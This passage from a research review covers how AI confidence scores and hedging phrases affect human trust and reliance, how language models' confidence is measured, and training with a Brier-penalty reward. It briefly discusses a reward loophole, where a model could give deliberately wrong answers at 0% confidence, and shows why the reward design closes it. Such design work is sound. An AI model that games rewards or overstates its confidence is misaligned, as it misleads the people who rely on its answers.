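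The size of the contrast is also uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the two sets contained different puzzles, so one set may have been easier or had more correct advice. The researchers also kept wrong and miscalibrated advice out of the first three puzzles to avoid putting people off. The confidence interval for the 20-point gain is narrow, from 18 to 23, but it accounts only for the number of responses, not for the small number of puzzles (eight) they came from.

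Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice 1.87, while calibrated advice scored 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09. The AI's expressed confidence affected the ratings more than whether that confidence was justified.

### Trust after confident errors

Users who see whether a model's predictions were right can learn how far to believe its confidence scores. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome. The questions had no real answers to look up, so participants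 had to rely on the score. In all, 297 people took part across several versions of the game.

In the ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right, and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these questions calibrated, but the confidence scores, like those in the calibrated puzzles, are better described as having high sensitivity. Every answer with confidence above 55% was right, and every answer with confidence below 45% was wrong. The rule that generated the scores implies an ECE of about 0.27, so the scores were far from calibrated in the usual sense.

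One group saw only ordinary questions. Another saw 10 ordinary questions, then 5 that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 more ordinary questions. The first group bet about 7 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 89% of the time, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the group that saw the confident errors.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people in each group. The earnings in the table cover the period after the errors.

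| Confident errors | Earnings per question | Average bet after question 40 | Right judgements up to question 40 | Right judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people gradually recovered most of their ability to judge when the AI was right, but their bets stayed low. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for each cent she bets, so betting 5.3 cents instead of 6.8 costs her about 1.2 cents per question.

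Underconfidence also did harm. Another group saw five correct answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. They lowered their bets less than people who had seen five confident errors, but they earned almost as little afterwards, 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0. In another version that mixed trivia with mathematics, confident errors in one subject lowered bets by about 0.9 cents in that subject and 0.5 cents in the other.

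Some of this caution was reasonable, because participants could not know that the confident errors were over. In real use, a run of such errors may mean that the model or its data has changed. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of trust as long-lasting, but the game took less than seven minutes on average. They point out that people who use a system only occasionally might be less affected.

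The experiment also adds to doubts about deliberately exaggerating a model's confidence. When people learn the outcomes, a few confident errors may undo any benefit from the exaggeration.

### Training people's own confidence

When a person disagrees with a model, she may compare its confidence with her own. This comparison can mislead her even if the model is calibrated, because people are often overconfident. In the first experiment by Ma and colleagues, which had 94 participants, people whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy made more errors after both right and wrong advice. The correlations were moderate, at 0.40 and 0.34. They may partly reflect skill, because someone who is often wrong without knowing it will have a high calibration error and also give more wrong final answers.

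In a second experiment, 241 people predicted incomes without any AI. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of improving people's confidence with no training at all:

- Some participants had to explain why their prediction might be wrong before they stated their confidence.
- Others could bet on each prediction.
- A third group first made 20 practice predictions, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. They then saw a reliability diagram of their own answers.

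The explaining, betting and feedback groups were all more accurate than the untrained group. Explaining and feedback also reduced people's calibration error, but betting did not. Participants found arguing against themselves mentally demanding. The untrained group had the worst calibration, but it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups rated theirs.

Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with an AI that showed its confidence. The 57 people who had received feedback were better calibrated than the 60 who had not. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. They rejected correct advice less often and made better decisions overall, but they accepted wrong advice about as often as the group without feedback.

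This is hard to credit entirely to better confidence, because feedback also gave people 20 extra cases with the correct answers, from which they could learn to predict incomes. A comparison group with the same practice but no information about its confidence would have separated the two effects.

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) gives a further reason for doubt. In the first of two studies, again with the income task, Cau and Spano classified 90.6% of 128 people as overconfident and 0.8% as underconfident. In the second, 159 people received feedback on their confidence and then made 20 more predictions. Without AI help, neither their accuracy nor their calibration improved after the feedback. Ma and colleagues compared trained people with untrained ones, while Cau and Spano compared the same people's results in two phases, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other.

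People were more accurate with AI help, and in one version they were also better calibrated. But Cau and Spano attribute this to excessive agreement with the AI, in both answers and confidence, rather than careful assessment of its advice. They also cite evidence that people's confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays and stays there after the AI is removed. A doctor whose confidence copies the model's may look well calibrated, but she can no longer decide when to overrule the model by comparing her confidence with its.

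### How far the results carry

The most consistent finding is that people follow advice more readily when it comes with higher confidence. Experiments have found this with census data, city photographs and logic puzzles, and with confidence shown as frequencies, percentages and labels. The experiments that measured accuracy also fit a common explanation, that relying more on confident advice improves decisions when the high-confidence answers tend to be right and people can improve on the low-confidence ones.

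There is less evidence on whether showing a score is better than hiding it. Only Zhang and colleagues and the first experiment by Ma and colleagues compared the two. Neither found a gain in accuracy, but both used the income task, in which lay people know little that the model does not. Li and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues showed everyone a confidence figure or label, so their results show the harm that misleading confidence can do compared with better confidence, but not whether showing confidence is better than showing none. The trials of prediction sets suggest that a benefit is possible, because the sets helped people who would otherwise have had no sign of the model's uncertainty.

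The best format for showing confidence is also unsettled. Zhang and colleagues stated confidence as a frequency because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues used labels because researchers disagree about how to classify the numbers, with 75% counting as high confidence in one study and medium in another. Neither team tested its format against an alternative, but Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of medical images by Cao, Liu and Huang in which how uncertainty was presented affected reliance.

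The results on recovery of trust come from a single betting game with invented questions, and those on training come from a single prediction task. Hardly any participants in these experiments had professional knowledge of the task. A doctor might gain more from a confidence score than they did, because she can examine the patient again when the score is low. She might also be more cautious. Li and colleagues expect people to behave differently when mistakes are serious. In medicine, a missed illness can do far more harm than a false alarm, whereas players in the betting game lost exactly as much for a wrong judgement as they earned for a right one.

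## How sure do language models say they are, and how do readers take it?

People in the experiments above saw a model's confidence as a figure or label beside each answer. A language model's answer usually comes without such a figure. Unless a developer obtains one from the model and shows it, readers must judge from the wording how much to believe the answer.

### Four sources of a confidence value

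Suppose a doctor asks a language model which painkiller most often causes acute liver failure when taken in overdose. The right answer is paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US).

Token probabilities require the least extra computing of any measure of a language model's confidence. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next, so reading these probabilities takes almost no additional computing. Not every provider discloses them, however. They are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions, where one can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. In free text, they measure confidence in a particular wording. If the model gives 40% to "paracetamol" and 30% to "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug, neither figure is its confidence in that drug. To estimate confidence in the answer itself, one can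 show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem, with models that reason at length before answering. Such a model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it writes the answer down, so the words that state the answer have a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

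A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, either as a number ("80%") or as a phrase ("I'm fairly sure"). This works with any model and adds only a few words to the answer. But the number is generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right. Damani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues that found that models' stated confidence was too high.

Another method is to ask the same question several times, letting the model's random choice of words vary, and count how often the answers agree. It does not require access to token probabilities, but ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one. Suppose the doctor's question produces these ten answers:

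| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| Paracetamol | 4 |
| Acetaminophen | 3 |
| Ibuprofen | 2 |
| Aspirin | 1 |

By exact wording, the most common answer has only 40% agreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, avoids this problem by grouping answers that mean the same. Paracetamol and acetaminophen form one group with 7 answers, and the other groups have 2 and 1. The entropy of the groups is

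−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.16 bits

Without the grouping, the entropy would be 1.85 bits, and the model would seem less certain than it is. The semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers named the right drug, under either name, and 3.32 bits if they named ten different drugs.

Semantic entropy requires repeated sampling and extra computation to decide which answers mean the same thing. It is not a probability, so a doctor who wants to compare it with her decision threshold needs a record of past questions that shows how often answers with an entropy of 1.16 bits are right. Like simple agreement, it measures consistency. If the model wrongly answered "ibuprofen" all ten times, the agreement would be 100% and the entropy 0.

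Long answers are difficult for all four methods. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That figure may be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't use it to find the claim she should check. Sampling is also harder with long answers, because two of them seldom match on every claim. Ten answers that agree on nine of ten claims could still form ten groups, which gives the maximum entropy. Splitting each answer into claims and estimating confidence in each one solves this, but ten claims with ten samples each require a hundred comparisons.

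### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it, often with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that people prefer or that are correct. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence that post-training can damage calibration, and Damani and colleagues cite it for that point. The damage may be greater for some sources of confidence than for others. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence stated by models trained on human preferences could be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

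*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which a person who could see a target pattern told the model which of 24 similar pieces to place and where. The model had to work out which piece the person meant. Average confidence in the chosen piece, measured by token probabilities, was 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44. Asking separately for a probability for each candidate piece reduced the ECE to 0.15.

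These stated probabilities reflected the errors caused by vague instructions much better than those caused by similar pieces. As instructions became vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated probabilities rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, equivalent to going from about 4 equally likely pieces to 16. The models were underconfident when the instructions were precise, because they made no errors but still spread their probability over several pieces. When the set contained pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the stated uncertainty barely changed.

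The models also seldom told their partner that they were uncertain. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, and GPT-5, which asked most often, after 16.7%. A single puzzle task is weak evidence of how well these models are calibrated when they answer questions. But in a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, four recent models answered too often even when they were told the penalty for errors. This also suggests that models newer than GPT-4 are still overconfident.

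### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like right-or-wrong tests, this encourages guessing, and the confidence the model states has no effect on its reward. Damani and colleagues add a penalty, the Brier score of the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

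Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its average reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, even though this avoids the penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the Brier score makes it best to state q = p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average, one with a 40% chance gets 0.16, and one that is certain to be wrong gets 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

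Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn −0.21, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues see this danger in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. The same problem would arise if log loss replaced the Brier score, because log loss has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, again less than a deliberately wrong one.

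They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares results on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. Sensitivity is again the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

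| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA sensitivity | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

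After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model seems to have stated almost 100% confidence in everything. Its ECE equals its error rate on both kinds of question (37% and 46%), as it would if the model were always certain, and its sensitivity is 0.5. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, which is true of the other six datasets, but on HotpotQA the ECE fell because accuracy rose, narrowing the gap between confidence and accuracy.

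The Brier penalty improved both calibration and sensitivity with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did slightly better than training a second model to judge the first one's answers, which requires training and running two large models. Much of the improvement came from the reward itself. When the researchers told the model not to write an analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long. Asking the model trained on the ordinary reward to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

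The penalty reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a sensitivity of 0.78 against 0.67. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. The trained model sometimes gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question, with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right. The experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they do not show how well the method works on the much larger models most people use.

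Later work changes what the reward measures. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy.

### What readers infer from an answer

Readers of ordinary answers don't see these figures. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely readers' confidence in an answer matches the model's own. They showed 301 people in the United States answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not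 show it to participants.

In the first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, readers' estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had a sensitivity of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities.

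The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that low confidence was about as common as high confidence, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A reader who knew how well such models usually do would expect higher accuracy. But the choice of questions would not explain why readers' estimates were hardly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

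A second experiment varied the wording. Each answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or a similar phrase, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in an answer when its opening phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them recognise right answers. Their sensitivity was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

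The abstract of *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports a similar effect in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources and inconsistencies give readers something to check that length alone does not.

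Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the judgements where the two happened to match, such as when the model had low confidence and the answer began with "I am not sure". In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. No participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. Readers might do better still with such a system, because they could learn that its phrases were informative.

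Matched wording did not make the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. As in the income task, people could learn that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to replace it with.

### Hedges and everyday phrases

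Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of hedging in an experiment with 404 people, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. When an answer began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less likely to agree with the system and were more accurate. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects. Poelitz and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hedging lowers acceptance without improving accuracy, but the study's abstract reports that accuracy improved.

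Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after seeing only its opening phrase:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

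All the reported rates are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 judgements per phrase, so a difference of a few points means little. But the rates for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 points, and a developer might easily treat the two phrases as equivalent.

The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the AI's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. Each of the three experiments had 50 players, and each player saw replies from several AIs.

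One experiment compared an AI that mixed moderate phrases with confident ones to an AI that mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful AI. "I'm pretty sure" seems stronger from a speaker who usually hedges than from one who is usually certain. Both AIs could be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal this difference in reliance.

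In another experiment, adding greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than two points on average. Zhou and colleagues also report a 30% difference in reliance linked to how competent the AI seemed. This compares players who formed different impressions of the AI, so it doesn't show that making an AI seem more competent would raise reliance by that much.

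The remaining experiment varied the subject of the questions. Players relied on 90% of answers in college mathematics and 83% in law after confident phrases, and on 15% and 7% after doubtful ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliance was higher in mathematics because people expect machines to be good at calculation. Each subject had its own questions, so the mathematics questions may also have been harder for players to judge.

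A hedge helps only if it appears on wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings from their puzzle task and asked whether the model had chosen the piece its partner meant. With the model's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages for wrong choices. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of wrong choices and still accepted 74% of right ones.

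Those hedges were unrealistically accurate because the researchers knew which choices were wrong. When the researchers used the model's stated uncertainty to decide where to hedge, participants deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions, and the hedges could do more harm than good. The model's uncertainty separated right from wrong choices with a sensitivity of only about 0.55.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

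A long answer could have a separate mark on each doubtful part. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this against showing no uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

One group saw a single bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty (the relation level). A third saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red (the token level). The table gives the share of cases in which participants agreed with the model, clicked a link or searched the web, and the share they got right.

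| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| Claims and arguments | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

Marking words was meant as a warning, but it made people agree with the model more often. Agreement rose by about six points both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so the marks did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason they did not help is that token probabilities concern wording. In the painkiller example, the display would shade "paracetamol" because "acetaminophen" was also likely, although both name the same drug. A mostly unshaded answer may also reassure readers.

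The diagram led participants to check answers less often, and they reported relying on the model more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it presented uncertainty clearly enough for people to judge an answer without looking further. Part of the reduction may have been sensible, because people with the diagram searched the web in only 16% of cases where the model was right, compared with 34% where it was wrong. The 34% was about the same as the overall rate without any uncertainty display. Participants who saw the diagram also felt less sure of their own answers.

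None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each level had its own display and the word level took its confidence from a different source than the other two. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that these differences reflect how such systems work in practice. They did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, so a display based on better estimates might have helped more.

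### Can simulated readers replace people?

Because readers respond to phrasing, subject matter and display, a developer might have to repeat these experiments after every change to a model. Simulating readers with another language model would be much cheaper. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), Wang and Hu tested this idea against the published results of the Rel-A.I. experiment on subject matter. They gave language models the same 90 questions with confident, moderate or doubtful phrases, and asked them whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

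The simulated readers behaved very differently from people and from one another. The smallest model never relied on an answer. Another, Phi-3.5, relied on doubtful answers 66% to 93% of the time, compared with 6% to 15% for people. Wang and Hu also tried larger models. They read the probabilities these models gave to relying on an answer and to looking it up, rather than sampling decisions. The most accurate of these models, Mistral Small, still differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average.

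A simulation could be useful despite such errors if it showed how reliance changes from one subject to another. Mistral Small's estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average. Estimates that assumed no difference between subjects would have been off by only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat of the experiment with people would be off by about 3.5 points, and they conclude that these models cannot replace human participants. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters on one experiment, so newer models might do better, but a developer would have to check them against people first.

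Simulations may still suggest what to test. When Wang and Hu paired every question with every AI specialty, Mistral Small relied on a confident answer 13 points more often if the specialty matched the question. The original experiment could not show whether people do the same, because it always paired each specialty with questions on that subject.

### Is the confidence wrong, or its expression?

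The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much the models' confidence and its wording each contribute to readers' misjudgments. The models' token probabilities had a sensitivity of about 0.75, halfway between chance (0.5) and perfect (1). Readers of ordinary explanations reached about 0.6, so by this measure more than half of the useful information in the models' confidence was lost. Better wording could recover some of it, but even readers who knew the models' exact confidence would often see high confidence in wrong answers.

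Damani and colleagues' results show that the most sensitive measure of confidence can differ between tasks, even with the same training method. After training on HotpotQA with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence had no sensitivity, but its token probabilities reached 0.72, the highest of any method on that dataset. The token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 and needed correction, but they contained information that the stated confidence did not. After the same kind of training on mathematics, token probabilities reached only 0.52, while the second model, which read the problem and the written solution, reached 0.78. The text therefore contained signs of error that neither the first model's token probabilities nor its stated confidence reflected.

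In the puzzle task, much of the problem was the confidence itself. Similar pieces led to many more errors but hardly changed the stated uncertainty, so different wording could not have warned readers. Before changing a model's phrasing, a developer can check for this problem by measuring sensitivity, which is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on questions with known answers. If sensitivity is high, matching the words to the confidence should help readers judge the answers. Otherwise, hedges will appear almost as often on right answers as on wrong ones.
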